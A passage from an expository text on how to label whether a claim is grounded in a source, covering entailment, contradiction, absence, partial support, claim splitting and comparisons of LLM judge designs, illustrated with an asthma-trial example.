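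An explanation can resolve a loose contradiction. "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee every day" seem to conflict, but both can be true if Cassie's job is to fetch coffee for the whole office. Chan and colleagues collected 275 pairs for which contradiction was the most common label among 100 annotators. None of the 275 was unanimous, and on average 62% of annotators chose contradiction. In one pair, the premise was that the National Football League semifinals were set, and the hypothesis was that "they" could not disclose when the dates would be set. Seventy annotators called this a contradiction, but the organisers might have set the dates and promised their sponsors not to disclose them. The researchers picked these pairs partly because they were contentious, so annotators would probably come much closer to full agreement on claim 7.

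They then asked 13 models to explain away the 195 pairs that their judge also labelled as contradictions. An explanation succeeded if it did not contradict the premise and, together with the premise, entailed the hypothesis. The best model succeeded on 63% of the pairs and the worst on 11%.

A claim is not grounded in the source if a reader has to invent a second hospital in Glasgow to reconcile the two. The claim fails a yes-no check under either definition, but the label affects the repair. An editor who sees "contradiction" would change Glasgow to Leeds, while one who sees "absence" might look for another source. The loose definition therefore seems more useful here, provided that the judge does not search for ways to reconcile the two texts.

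### Assuming that both texts describe the same event

Bowman and colleagues illustrate a different difficulty with two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they are about the same sinking, but if they may be about different boats, both can be true and the label should be neutral.

Neither assumption works everywhere. Annotators who never assume a shared event will find contradictions only between universal statements. Claim 7 would become an absence, because its patients might belong to another trial with a different result. "No trial has ever found fewer attacks on this drug than on placebo" would still contradict the source. Annotators who always assume a shared event would have to say, absurdly, that "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich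 for lunch today", since no single event is both.

Entailment can also depend on the assumption that two phrases refer to the same thing. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if "the city" is New York.

Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem by having workers write every caption about a single photo. A worker who read that a dog was lying in the grass could assume it was the only dog in the picture and write a false caption about that dog. Williams and colleagues had no photos to link their sentences and were surprised that this mattered little. After trial and error with the instructions, their annotators agreed about as often as the caption annotators had.

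A summary is meant to describe its source, so a check on summaries can safely assume that both concern the same event. The assumption is riskier for retrieved passages, which may describe another trial of the same drug or another drug with a similar name. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) prompt their judges to treat a passage as irrelevant, neither supporting nor refuting the claim, if its subject merely shares a name with the claim's subject. An example is a passage about a planet when the claim is about a chemical element of the same name.

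Their study gave each judge a claim and a fixed packet of passages, usually eight, and allowed no searching. This separates errors in reading from errors in retrieval. The 300 claims came from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The dataset's verdict was "supported" for 105 of them, "refuted" for 105, "not enough information" for 45 and "conflicting evidence" for 45.

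### Numbers, dates and reported opinions

Two different numbers conflict only if they measure the same thing. The prompt in Pavlíček and colleagues' study has the judge match the entity, the event, the period and the population, and convert the units, before it compares any values. The same procedure gives these labels for the asthma report:

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison covered 84 days. | Entailment | Twelve weeks is 84 days |
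| The trial enrolled 250 adults. | Contradiction | Same count, different value |
| The trial enrolled roughly 250 adults. | Debatable | 240 is 250 to the nearest fifty |
| Over a full year, patients on the drug had 30% fewer attacks. | Absence | Different period |
| Among patients over 60, the drug cut attacks by 30%. | Absence | Different population |

Even the second row depends on the assumption that a plain count is exact. In strict logic, a trial that enrolled 250 adults also enrolled 240, so the two figures are compatible. Readers make this assumption, and a grounding check should too.

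Two different birth dates for one person contradict each other because a person is born only once, but different unemployment figures for two separate years can both be true.

Undated claims are harder to check. One claim in the study was that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the packet put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three of the four single judges answered "refuted", which matched the reference verdict. The researchers also tested a procedure called the Tribunal, in which two model roles quote evidence and a third, the auditor, judges each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to help. Code then applies fixed rules to the auditor's findings. One rule required the claim to include the period of a numerical comparison, and this claim had no date, so all six versions of the Tribunal declined to decide. "Refuted" seems the better answer, because readers will take an undated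 claim in the present tense to be about recent years, and every figure in the packet was less than half of 24%.

Reported opinions can also make an absence look like a contradiction. By writing "may", the authors leave open whether the drug works in severe asthma, so "The drug does not help people with severe asthma" is an absence. "The authors say the drug does not help people with severe asthma" is a contradiction, because it misreports their view.

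### What absence covers

A claim is absent when the source entails neither the claim nor its denial, which can happen for different reasons. Claim 6 adds a detail on the same subject. "The trial enrolled 240 adults aged 18 to 40" is a more specific version of something in the source. "Leeds United won the FA Cup in 1972" has nothing to do with the trial. All three are neutral in a three-label scheme, as are claims that are half supported and half absent, which the next section covers.

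An editor can fix the more specific claim by deleting the age range. If a check returns many unrelated pairs, the problem may be the search that chose the passages.

Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026), in *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, use a finer set of relations. Their system sorts the things mentioned in a hypothesis into those equivalent to or more general than something in the premise, those opposed to it, those more specific than it, and those unrelated to it. The last two groups correspond to neutral. The system turns these relations and other measurements into 17 numbers and feeds them to a simple statistical classifier. The classifier was right 83% of the time on a standard dataset with all three labels, and 96% of the time on a version containing only entailments and contradictions. Choosing between two labels is easier than choosing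 among three, so the difficulty of neutral pairs may not explain the whole gap.

People also agree less about neutral pairs. Bowman and colleagues had five people label each of about 57,000 caption pairs and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. It was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. One pair received three votes for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction. Its premise was "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella", and its hypothesis was that a happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella. A smile suggests happiness but doesn't prove it, and the costume may not be a fairy's. Neutral lies between the other two labels, so doubt about either of them leads to disagreement about neutral.

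Judge models differ in how often they use the label "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues compared two models from one family, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, on 300 claims. The smaller model gave this label to 93 claims and the larger one to 151, although it was the reference verdict for only 45. When they chose a different label, the larger model was right slightly more often (81% against 75%), but it got fewer claims right overall (156 against 186).

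In one case, the claim named two men jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage described the attack and the prison sentences but did not name the men. The smaller judge treated the missing names as a minor gap and answered "supported", which matched the reference verdict. The larger judge answered "not enough information" because nothing tied those names to the event. The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the larger judge followed its instructions more closely than the annotators followed their own standard. The researchers had also developed the prompt using the smaller model, so the result does not show that larger models are worse judges.

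### Why shared words mislead a checker

A checker that relies on shared words will confuse contradiction with entailment. Ten of the eleven words in claim 7 occur in the source's sentence about attacks, and the other, "more", reverses the meaning. Claim 8, a faithful paraphrase, also has eleven words, but only eight of them occur in that sentence. Ranking by overlap would therefore put the contradiction above the paraphrase.

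Bowman and colleagues tested a system that counted the word edits needed to turn the premise into the hypothesis. It classified each pair only as entailment or not entailment, and it was right 72% of the time. Always answering "not entailment" would have been right 66% of the time.

Similarity between embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent meaning, has a related weakness. The usual measure, cosine similarity, gives the same score in both directions, so, as Torres-Moreno and colleagues point out, it cannot show that "dog" implies "animal" but "animal" does not imply "dog". It would also fail to distinguish a claim that the source entails from a stronger claim that entails the source.

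When a source contains no evidence about a claim, shared wording can also make it look as if it does. Pavlíček and colleagues ran a second test with the relevant passages removed, leaving only passages written for other claims and chosen for their similar wording. The judges should usually have declined to give a verdict, but the smaller one still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims and the larger one on 21. Most of those verdicts matched the reference, so some of the remaining passages may have been relevant, or the models may have answered from memory.

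Other verdicts could not be excused this way. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and a leftover passage about an unrelated news story mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposing roles in one Tribunal quoted that passage as evidence against the claim. The auditor agreed that the claim came from a prank website, and the verdict was "refuted". The quotation was genuine, so checking that it appeared in the packet did not catch the mistake.

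### The same labels under other names

Several fields draw the same three-way distinction in different words.

| Field or scheme | The source entails the claim | The source contradicts it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
| Research on hallucination in summaries | Faithful | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| AttrScore | Attributable | Contradictory | Extrapolatory |
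| Fact-checking | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
| SciHal 2025 | Entailment | Contradiction | Unverifiable |

AttrScore, which Xiang Yue and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks whether a cited reference supports a generated statement. Its label "extrapolatory" means the reference does not contain enough information to decide.

The terms in the last column have different connotations. "Extrinsic hallucination" sounds like a falsehood, but the claim about the tablet may well be true. "Unverifiable" suggests that nobody could check the claim, though the drug's packaging would confirm or refute it. "Not enough information" usually describes the evidence a fact-checker has found so far, which another search may change. In a grounding check the source is fixed, so the label stays the same unless somebody adds a document.

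The SciHal 2025 competition tested these labels on answers from an AI research assistant. Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025) organised the competition at the publisher Elsevier and describe it in *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that won the three-label task. The organisers selected 500 real user questions, had the assistant answer each from scientific abstracts, and extracted claims from the answers. They then had a language model alter 75% of the claims to produce errors of every type.

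A second task used eight labels. Two of them split absence into "related but unverifiable", which fits claim 6, and "unrelated and unverifiable". The label "opposite meaning" fits claim 7. The remaining error labels were misrepresentation, missing information, numeric error and entity error.

Scores in the competition were low, as measured by F1, which combines the share of a label's uses that are correct with the share of its true cases that a system finds. Each system's score was the average F1 across labels, weighted by how often each label occurred. The winning entry on the three-label task combined the votes of three fine-tuned classifiers and scored 0.60. One of these classifiers scored 0.50 on the eight-label task and came second of the nine teams. Two general-purpose models of the time, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, scored 0.49 and 0.43 on the three-label task when prompted with the definitions.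 Telling DeepSeek-R1 to split each claim first lowered its score to 0.44, because it rejected whole claims over a single unsupported detail that the annotators had let pass.

The task was hard partly because the test set contained only claims on which an expert and a language model had first disagreed. The labels were also inconsistent. Schopf and colleagues found that when a claim included information missing from the reference, annotators sometimes marked it "contradiction" and sometimes "unverifiable", with almost identical justifications. A fine-tuned classifier can learn such habits from its training data, whereas a prompted model follows the definitions and loses points when the labels depart from them. The results are therefore weak evidence of which method would do better on consistently labelled claims.

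### Sources that disagree with each other

Suppose a search also returns a second document, which gives the enrolment of the Leeds trial as 204. The first document entails claim 1, that the trial enrolled 240 adults with mild asthma, and the second contradicts it.

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asks models to write down everything they know about a subject as short statements, then compares each statement with ten passages from Wikipedia and the web. If some passages support a statement and others contradict it, the judge must answer neutral. The score counts only entailed statements, so a statement on which sources disagree loses as much credit as one that no source mentions.

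Pavlíček and colleagues' judge has a separate "conflicting" label for claims that some passages establish and others directly contradict. The label applies only if nothing in the packet settles the disagreement. If the second document in the asthma example were a published correction, the right label for claim 1 would be "refuted".

A separate label preserves more information, but the judges hardly ever used it correctly. Of the 45 conflicting claims, the four single judges got 7, 1, 1 and 0 right. A majority vote over five readings by the best of them got 6 right, and no version of the Tribunal got any. The models were fairly small, ran in compressed form and had step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models might do better. But systems have long struggled with conflicting evidence on this dataset, AVeriTeC. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in a recent AVeriTeC competition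 scored above 0.1 on that class.

Having the judge answer neutral avoids the problem only if the judge notices the conflict. Giordano and Razniewski found that their judge agreed with people on 80% of 200 statements, but that figure covers all kinds of statements and does not show how often the judge followed the instruction about conflicts. A separate label still seems worth having as a warning to a human reader, who can open both documents, even if it is too unreliable to count in a score.

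### Checking for contradiction with a solver

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks assign similar labels by formal proof. They compare a chatbot's answer with a policy, a set of rules the system extracts from a document such as a staff handbook. According to AWS's documentation, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several language models first translate the user's question and the chatbot's answer into logical statements. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of logical and arithmetical statements all true, then tests the translations against the rules.

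One rule in the documentation makes full-time employees with more than 12 months' service eligible for parental leave. A user writes that they work full-time and have been there for 18 months, and the chatbot answers that they are eligible. The facts about the user become premises, and the answer becomes the claim to check, s. If D is the rules and premises together, four of the possible results correspond to the four combinations of whether D ⊨ s and whether D ⊨ ¬s. The definitions below follow AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*.

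| Result | Meaning | Closest label |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the premises and rules | Entailment |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts them | Contradiction |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false, depending on further assumptions | Absence |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises or rules contradict each other | Inconsistent source |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The text has more than one logical reading | None |
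| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeds what the system can process | None |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The system found nothing relevant that it could translate | None |

The answer about 18 months' service is VALID, and telling the same employee that they are not eligible would be INVALID. Telling a full-time employee with six months' service that they are not eligible would be SATISFIABLE if this is the only rule, because the rule gives one way to qualify and does not exclude others. Most readers of the handbook would still accept that answer. For a SATISFIABLE result, the system produces one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, so that a developer can see which condition is missing.

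Absence can take two forms in this system. SATISFIABLE means the policy has a variable for the matter but does not settle it. If the policy has no variable for it, the system cannot translate that part of the text and leaves it unchecked. A policy built from the asthma report would probably have a variable for enrolment but none for tablets, so the system could not translate claim 6.

When an answer contains several claims, its overall result is the worst result for any of them. The order from worst to best is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, IMPOSSIBLE, INVALID, SATISFIABLE and VALID. Ranking an unclear translation below a contradiction makes sense because the solver's proof, though mathematically sound, depends on the translation, and the language models can misread the text. To detect misreadings, the system measures how many of the models produced equivalent translations, and reports an ambiguity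 if too few did.

Even a VALID result covers only what the models translated. In AWS's example, a student says they can submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the result may still be VALID.

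## Partial support

Claim 5 is that the trial enrolled 240 adults and was funded by the drug's maker, but the asthma report supports only the enrollment figure. Many schemes give such claims a separate label, such as "partially supported", rather than calling them neutral. The label's meaning varies between schemes, and a judge that handles one meaning well can do badly on another.

### Half-supported claims, overstated claims and incomplete answers

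The label covers three different situations:

| Situation | Example | What the source supports | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-supported claim | The trial enrolled 240 adults and was funded by the drug's maker. | One part of the claim | Cut the funding |
| Overstated claim | The drug helps people with severe asthma. | A weaker version of the claim | Add "may" |
| Incomplete answer | Asked who took part and what the trial found, a model replies only that 240 adults with mild asthma took part. | Everything in the answer | Add the 18% difference in attacks |

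An incomplete answer that the source entails should pass a grounding check. It counts as partial only in comparison with a reference answer, which is supposed to contain everything a good answer needs. If the whole source served as the reference, almost every summary would be incomplete, because summaries leave things out.

"A and B" entails "A", so a half-supported claim is always stronger than the part that the source supports. An overstated claim is also stronger than what the source supports, so logic alone does not separate the two kinds. Claim 5 can be split at the "and" into two statements, one of them grounded, whereas claim 4 is a single statement that an editor has to weaken.

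A usable definition of partial support has to specify what counts as a part of a claim. If it required only that the source and the claim both entail some sentence, every claim would pass. For example, Claim 6 and the asthma report both entail "The drug is sold as a tablet or the trial enrolled 240 adults". In practice, what counts as a part depends on the person or program that splits the claim.

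Published schemes mix the three situations. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) defines partial support as a passage supporting some of the information in a sentence "but other parts of the sentence are not supported". TREC is a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. In this one, people and GPT-4o labelled how well each sentence was supported by the passages it cited. The definition fits claim 5 well but claim 4 poorly. "No support" fits claim 4 no better, because it requires the passage to be "completely irrelevant". That requirement also excludes claim 7, which reverses the passage's result, because the passage is highly relevant. The prompt for GPT-4o omits the relevance condition, so the model judges only whether the citation supports any part of the statement.

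One sentence in the TREC data said that an 11-year age gap and John Mayer's reputation as a playboy had strained Taylor Swift's relationship with him, leaving her feeling taken advantage of. The sentence cited three passages, but to save money the judges read only the first. That passage mentioned the age gap and the reputation but not the strain, and both the human judge and GPT-4o chose "partial support". Some sentences with this label may therefore be fully supported when all their cited passages are considered.

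*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that answers questions from a company's internal documents. Its judge prompt defines "Partial" circularly, as a source that "only partially entails or supports" the text, so the meaning has to come from the examples. In the example for "Partial", one wrong setting causes a login failure in the source, and the claim overstates this as a broken authentication system. In the example for "No", a command removes a user from the database but keeps the audit logs, and the claim is that it erases all the user's data with no trace. Part of that claim is right, so someone following the TREC wording might call it partial.

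*InsightRAG* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks the citations in machine-written literature surveys with a judge prompt that combines two of the meanings in one definition. A claim is partially supported if the cited paper "supports only part of the claim or the claim overstates it". The judge must also list the unsupported parts, which would let a reader separate the two cases afterwards. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) uses the label for answers that are correct but omit some of the reference. Rates of partial support therefore can't be compared across these schemes.

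### From labels on parts to a label on the whole

When "and" joins the parts of a claim, these rules give a label for the whole:

| Labels on the parts | Label on the whole |
|---|---|
| All entailed | Entailment |
| At least one contradicted | Contradiction |
| Some entailed, the rest absent | Partial support |
| All absent | Absence |

One contradicted part makes the whole claim contradicted, because "A and B" is true only if both are. "The trial enrolled 240 adults and found that patients had more attacks on the drug" therefore contradicts the source, although its first half is correct. An editor still needs a label for each part to know which half to change.

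The rules can miss a contradiction that appears only when the parts of a claim are combined. Suppose a model writes that 150 adults received the drug and 150 received the placebo. The asthma report does not give the size of either group, so each half of the claim is absent from it. But the two groups would total 300 adults, and the trial enrolled 240. A check that labels only the parts would report that the claim is absent from the source instead of contradicted by it.

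Other connectives need different rules. A claim of the form "A or B" needs support for only one part. The claim "The trial enrolled only 240 adults because the drug's maker cut its budget" also contains a causal link, which is lost if a splitter returns only the enrolment and the budget cut.

*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from Wikipedia, uses a simpler version of the rules. Each claim is a Wikipedia sentence, and its source is the web article or articles it cites. GPT-3.5 split each sentence into subclaims, three on average, and annotators labelled each subclaim as supported, partially supported or not supported. A rule then labelled the sentence supported if all its subclaims were supported, not supported if none were even partially supported, and partially supported in every other case. There was no label for contradiction, so a sentence with one half supported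 and the other contradicted was also labelled partially supported.

The rule greatly changed the distribution of labels:

| | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclaims | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |
| Whole claims | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |

If support for each subclaim were independent of the others, about 17% of claims with three subclaims would have full support (0.558³). The actual share is nearly twice that, which suggests that supported subclaims tend to occur together. The table also shows that, even after splitting, nearly a fifth of the subclaims were partially supported. On average, annotators marked a quarter of the words or word fragments in these subclaims as unsupported.

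These percentages do not describe Wikipedia as a whole, because the sample favoured difficult sentences. Kamoi and colleagues dropped sentences that did not split, those that split into more than six subclaims, and those where an older classifier labelled every subclaim as entailed. Only 16% of the sentences remained.

Classifiers that return scores need a rule for combining numbers. Suppose a classifier gives the enrolment half of claim 5 an entailment score of 0.98 and the funding half 0.05. The ordinary average is 0.52, which hides the unsupported half. The minimum is 0.05, but taking the minimum lets one mistake by the splitter or the classifier sink a sound claim. Kamoi and colleagues chose the harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

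2 / (1/0.98 + 1/0.05) ≈ 0.10

One way to combine subclaim scores is to keep the result close to the lowest score while taking the others into account. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a contest on checking numerical claims, instead averages the scores of up to two subclaims with the score of the original claim. Including the original claim's score gives some protection when the claim is split badly, but a plain average can still hide the fact that half the claim is unsupported.

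### What splitting changes

Splitting claim 5 replaces one neutral or partial label with an entailment and an absence. It also changes any score that counts claims. Under a yes-no check, the unsplit sentence scores 0 out of 1 and the split one scores 1 out of 2. A splitter that also separated "The trial enrolled adults" from "The trial enrolled 240 people" would raise the score to 2 out of 3 without any change to the text. So two faithfulness scores are comparable only if the same splitter produced the claims for both.

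There is good evidence that splitting claims can make them easier to classify. Kamoi and colleagues ran the same classifiers with and without splitting and measured how often each scored a random supported claim above a random unsupported one. On the 500 longest claims from a fact-checking dataset, splitting raised this rate from 80% to 87% for a smaller classifier and from 91% to 93% for a larger one. On a set of long paraphrases, it helped the smaller classifier but made the larger one slightly worse. Weaker classifiers seem to gain more from shorter claims.

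Most of the splits were sound. Workers who checked the splits of 700 Wikipedia sentences found that 8.6% of the sentences had lost information or gained a subclaim that misrepresented them. More recently, two researchers read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 responses (*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, 2026). One claim misstated the response, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text.

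A claim without its context can get the wrong label. If a splitter turns the second half of claim 5 into "It was funded by the drug's maker", a search may return a report on another trial, and the judge may mark the claim as supported. Restoring the context can make a subclaim too long. One WiCE subclaim begins "The fresco is of figures", and identifying the fresco would take many words. The missing context did little harm in WiCE, probably because the cited articles were already about the right subject. Kamoi and colleagues expect it to matter more when a system has to search for its evidence.

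A splitter can also lose a qualification. It could turn "The authors say the drug may help people with severe asthma" into "The drug helps people with severe asthma". The check would then reject a faithful sentence because of an overstatement the splitter introduced. *CREDENCE* (2026) warns that splitters can drop the people or things that a claim is about. A language model asked to repair its own splits can also create new compound claims while fixing the old ones.

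*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a method that keeps the structure without rewriting the subclaims. The method divides a claim by who, what, when, where, why and how, retrieves evidence for each part, and scores that evidence against the full claim. A passage about the funding of another trial should then score badly, because the full claim also mentions 240 adults.

Splitting an answer into very small claims also makes false rejections more likely when one failed claim is enough to reject the whole answer. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent. It would reject 45% of fully grounded answers with 30 claims each, compared with 6% of those with three. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* similarly reports that the system predicted "not supported" too often on a set of long chatbot answers that averaged more than 30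 subclaims.

Studies disagree on whether splitting claims helps overall. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that the answer depends on what the final judge receives along with the parts. They split 399 rumours, posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, into 1,169 subclaims. Annotators used news articles to label each subclaim as true, false or unverified, and highlighted the sentences that justified the label. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false. The scores below are F1 averaged over the two verdicts.

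| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all the evidence | 0.56 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.63 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Subclaims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.55 |
| Subclaims without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.58 |
| Subclaims with labels predicted by Qwen3-14B, each with its own evidence | 0.60 |
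| Subclaims with labels predicted by Qwen3-14B, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.43 |

The clearest gain came from combining correct labels with evidence chosen for each subclaim, both provided by human annotators. An automatic pipeline has to predict the labels, and if it also repeats all the evidence for every subclaim, it matches the setup in the bottom row, which scored well below a judge that never splits claims. On a second, larger fact-checking dataset, adding unlabelled subclaims and repeating the evidence lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.69.

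The kind of labelling error may also matter. Akhter and colleagues also predicted the labels with a small neural network, which was less accurate than Qwen3-14B (an F1 of 0.46 against 0.57) but assigned the label "unverified" about twice as often. The final verdicts based on its labels were nearly as good, at 0.58 with separate evidence and 0.44 with repeated evidence. They conclude that abstaining harms the final verdict less than a confident mistake does. This is plausible, but the network's results varied too much between runs to establish it.

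### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

All of these methods split the text being checked. Zhang compared four designs for a judge and showed that this is the wrong text to split when answers are incomplete. Each design used one call to give a language model a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and to ask it whether the candidate was supported, partially supported or unsupported.

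- *Splitting the candidate.* The judge lists the candidate's claims and checks each against the reference.
- *Holistic rubric.* The judge considers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without listing claims.
- *Splitting the reference.* The judge lists the reference's claims and checks whether the candidate covers each one.
- *Splitting both.* The judge does both checks in the same call.

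The questions came from three datasets, 200 from each. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several readings, QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question had two rows, making 400 rows per dataset. In one row, the candidate was an exact copy of the reference, labeled "supported". In the other, the ASQA and QAMPARI candidates contained the first half of the dataset's list of short answers and were labeled "partially supported", while the TruthfulQA candidates were wrong answers labeled "unsupported".

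Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite judged with all four designs, and Sonnet 4.6 judged only with the candidate split and the rubric. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the judges.

| Design | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the candidate | 55.0–77.8% | 92.8–97.5% | 96.3–97.8% |
| Holistic rubric | 69.8–85.0% | 99.3–99.8% | 93.0–97.0% |
| Splitting the reference | 86.8–97.5% | 99.5–99.8% | 95.5–98.5% |
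| Splitting both | 75.5–90.0% | 98.3–99.3% | 96.8–98.0% |

A judge that answered "supported" every time would score 50% on ASQA, so a score of 55% is very poor. All the designs accepted at least 94% of the exact copies and differed mostly on the other rows. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers as partial when splitting the candidate, 47% with the rubric, and 87% when splitting the reference.

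One ASQA question was about when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gave 28 July 1923 and added that work on the arch began only on 26 October 1928. The candidate gave just the 1923 date. Opus 4.6 labelled the candidate "supported" when it split the candidate into claims, and "partially supported" when it used the rubric or split the reference. Splitting the candidate produces only the 1923 claim, which is correct, so the missing arch date is never checked.

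Splitting the answer into claims and checking each against the reference tests whether the reference entails the answer. Completeness is the reverse relation, in which the answer entails the reference. To test it, a judge has to look for each of the reference's claims in the answer.

A misconception, by contrast, is stated in the candidate itself. For example, one TruthfulQA question asks which side of the road one has to drive on. The reference answer was that it depends on the country, and the candidate answer was that one has to drive on the right. Opus 4.6 correctly labeled the candidate "unsupported" when it split the candidate, but only "partially supported" when it used the rubric. On this dataset, splitting the candidate did at least as well as the rubric for all four judges, and the advantage was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6.

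On ASQA, splitting both texts did worse than splitting the reference alone. It also used over 70% more tokens than the rubric, while splitting the reference alone used about 28% more. On QAMPARI, the rubric was already almost perfect, so splitting the reference used more tokens but improved the results very little.

### How far the comparison reaches

The rubric also mentioned completeness, which the main prompt for splitting the candidate did not, so Zhang tried a version of that prompt that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness" on 50 ASQA rows. Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with it, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the rubric. Allowing longer outputs did not close the gap either.

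Another test suggests that the output format explains much of the gap. The judge received the rubric and an instruction not to split, but had to fill in the same lists of supported and unsupported claims as in the candidate design. Opus 4.6 scored 80% and GPT-4.1 scored 62%, much closer to their scores for splitting the candidate (78% and 58%) than to those for the ordinary rubric (88% and 72%). Unlike the ordinary rubric's output, those lists have no field for missing points. The evidence is weak because the test had only 50 rows, but adding a field for omissions would be easy to try.

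The requested output also put the verdict before the lists, so a judge that followed this order gave its verdict before listing any claims. The experiment therefore tests the effect of instructing a judge, in a single prompt, to split the answer into claims. A pipeline that extracts the claims first, labels them in separate calls and then combines the labels might behave differently, although it would still not record what the answer left out.

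Splitting the reference scores high largely because of how the rows were made. The incomplete ASQA answers were created by removing half of the short answers, and this design checks for missing reference content. The labels also reward strict completeness, which readers may not want. Zhang labelled 60 rows by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all of them incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered fully supported. One of the nine answered a question about when the states ratified the 13th Amendment. It gave the right date, 6 December 1865, but omitted the earlier date on which the amendment passed, which the reference included.

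Those nine rows were enough to reverse the ranking:

| Correct out of 60 | Splitting the candidate | Holistic rubric | Splitting the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, constructed labels | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Opus 4.6, Zhang's labels | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1, constructed labels | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1, Zhang's labels | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, constructed labels | 48 | 50 | 55 |
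| Gemini Flash Lite, Zhang's labels | 55 | 53 | 52 |

Under Zhang's labels, splitting the candidate beats the rubric, but only by one or two rows. One person assigned the labels, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts, so the reversal in ranking shows only that the ranking depends on how "partial" is defined.

Zhang also had Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 write their own answers to 50 ASQA questions. The judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of these 100 answers as complete. Some of the answers probably did omit something important, but nobody checked how many. Zhang also shortened each answer to make an incomplete version, but in 25 cases this only added a full stop. The accuracy figures from this test are therefore hard to interpret. The low acceptance rate is still a reason to avoid using any detailed text as a checklist, because a judge that splits the reference will penalise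 an answer for leaving out details that weren't needed to answer the question.

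## Claims stronger than the source

One claim is stronger than another if it entails the other and the other does not entail it. "The drug helps people with severe asthma" is stronger than "The drug may help people with severe asthma". A source that entails a claim also entails every weaker version of it (if D ⊨ s and s ⊨ w, then D ⊨ w), but it may not entail a stronger version. A grounding check will therefore usually pass a claim that slightly understates the source, but should fail one that slightly overstates it.

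### How a claim gains strength

The first and third source sentences below come from the asthma report. The others are invented.

| Change | Source | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hedge disappears | The authors say the drug may also help people with severe asthma. | The drug helps people with severe asthma. | Absence |
| "Most" becomes "all" | Most patients finished the trial. | All the patients finished the trial. | Absence, though many readers would say contradiction |
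| A past result becomes a general truth | Patients on the drug had 18% fewer attacks than patients on placebo. | Patients on the drug have fewer attacks than patients on placebo. | Absence |
| A condition disappears | The drug works if patients take it daily. | The drug works. | Absence |
| Correlation becomes cause | Patients who slept well had fewer attacks. | Sleeping well prevents attacks. | Absence |
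| A rounded number becomes exact | About 240 adults enrolled. | Exactly 240 adults enrolled. | Absence |

All six are absences in strict logic. The second is a close call, because "most" carries the implicature that some patients dropped out.

Claim 4, in the first row, drops both "The authors say" and "may". The annotation rules in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* allow a summary to state a quotation or citation as fact if the document clearly identifies who made it. "The drug may help people with severe asthma" would therefore pass, but claim 4 fails because it also drops "may". The rules require a summary to convey the uncertainty when the document attributes a statement to an anonymous source.

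### When vaguer wording makes a stronger claim

Deleting a detail or choosing a vaguer word usually weakens a sentence, but negation reverses the effect. If A entails B, then "not B" entails "not A". "The drug helps" entails "The drug may help", so "The drug cannot possibly help" entails "The drug does not help", but not the other way round.

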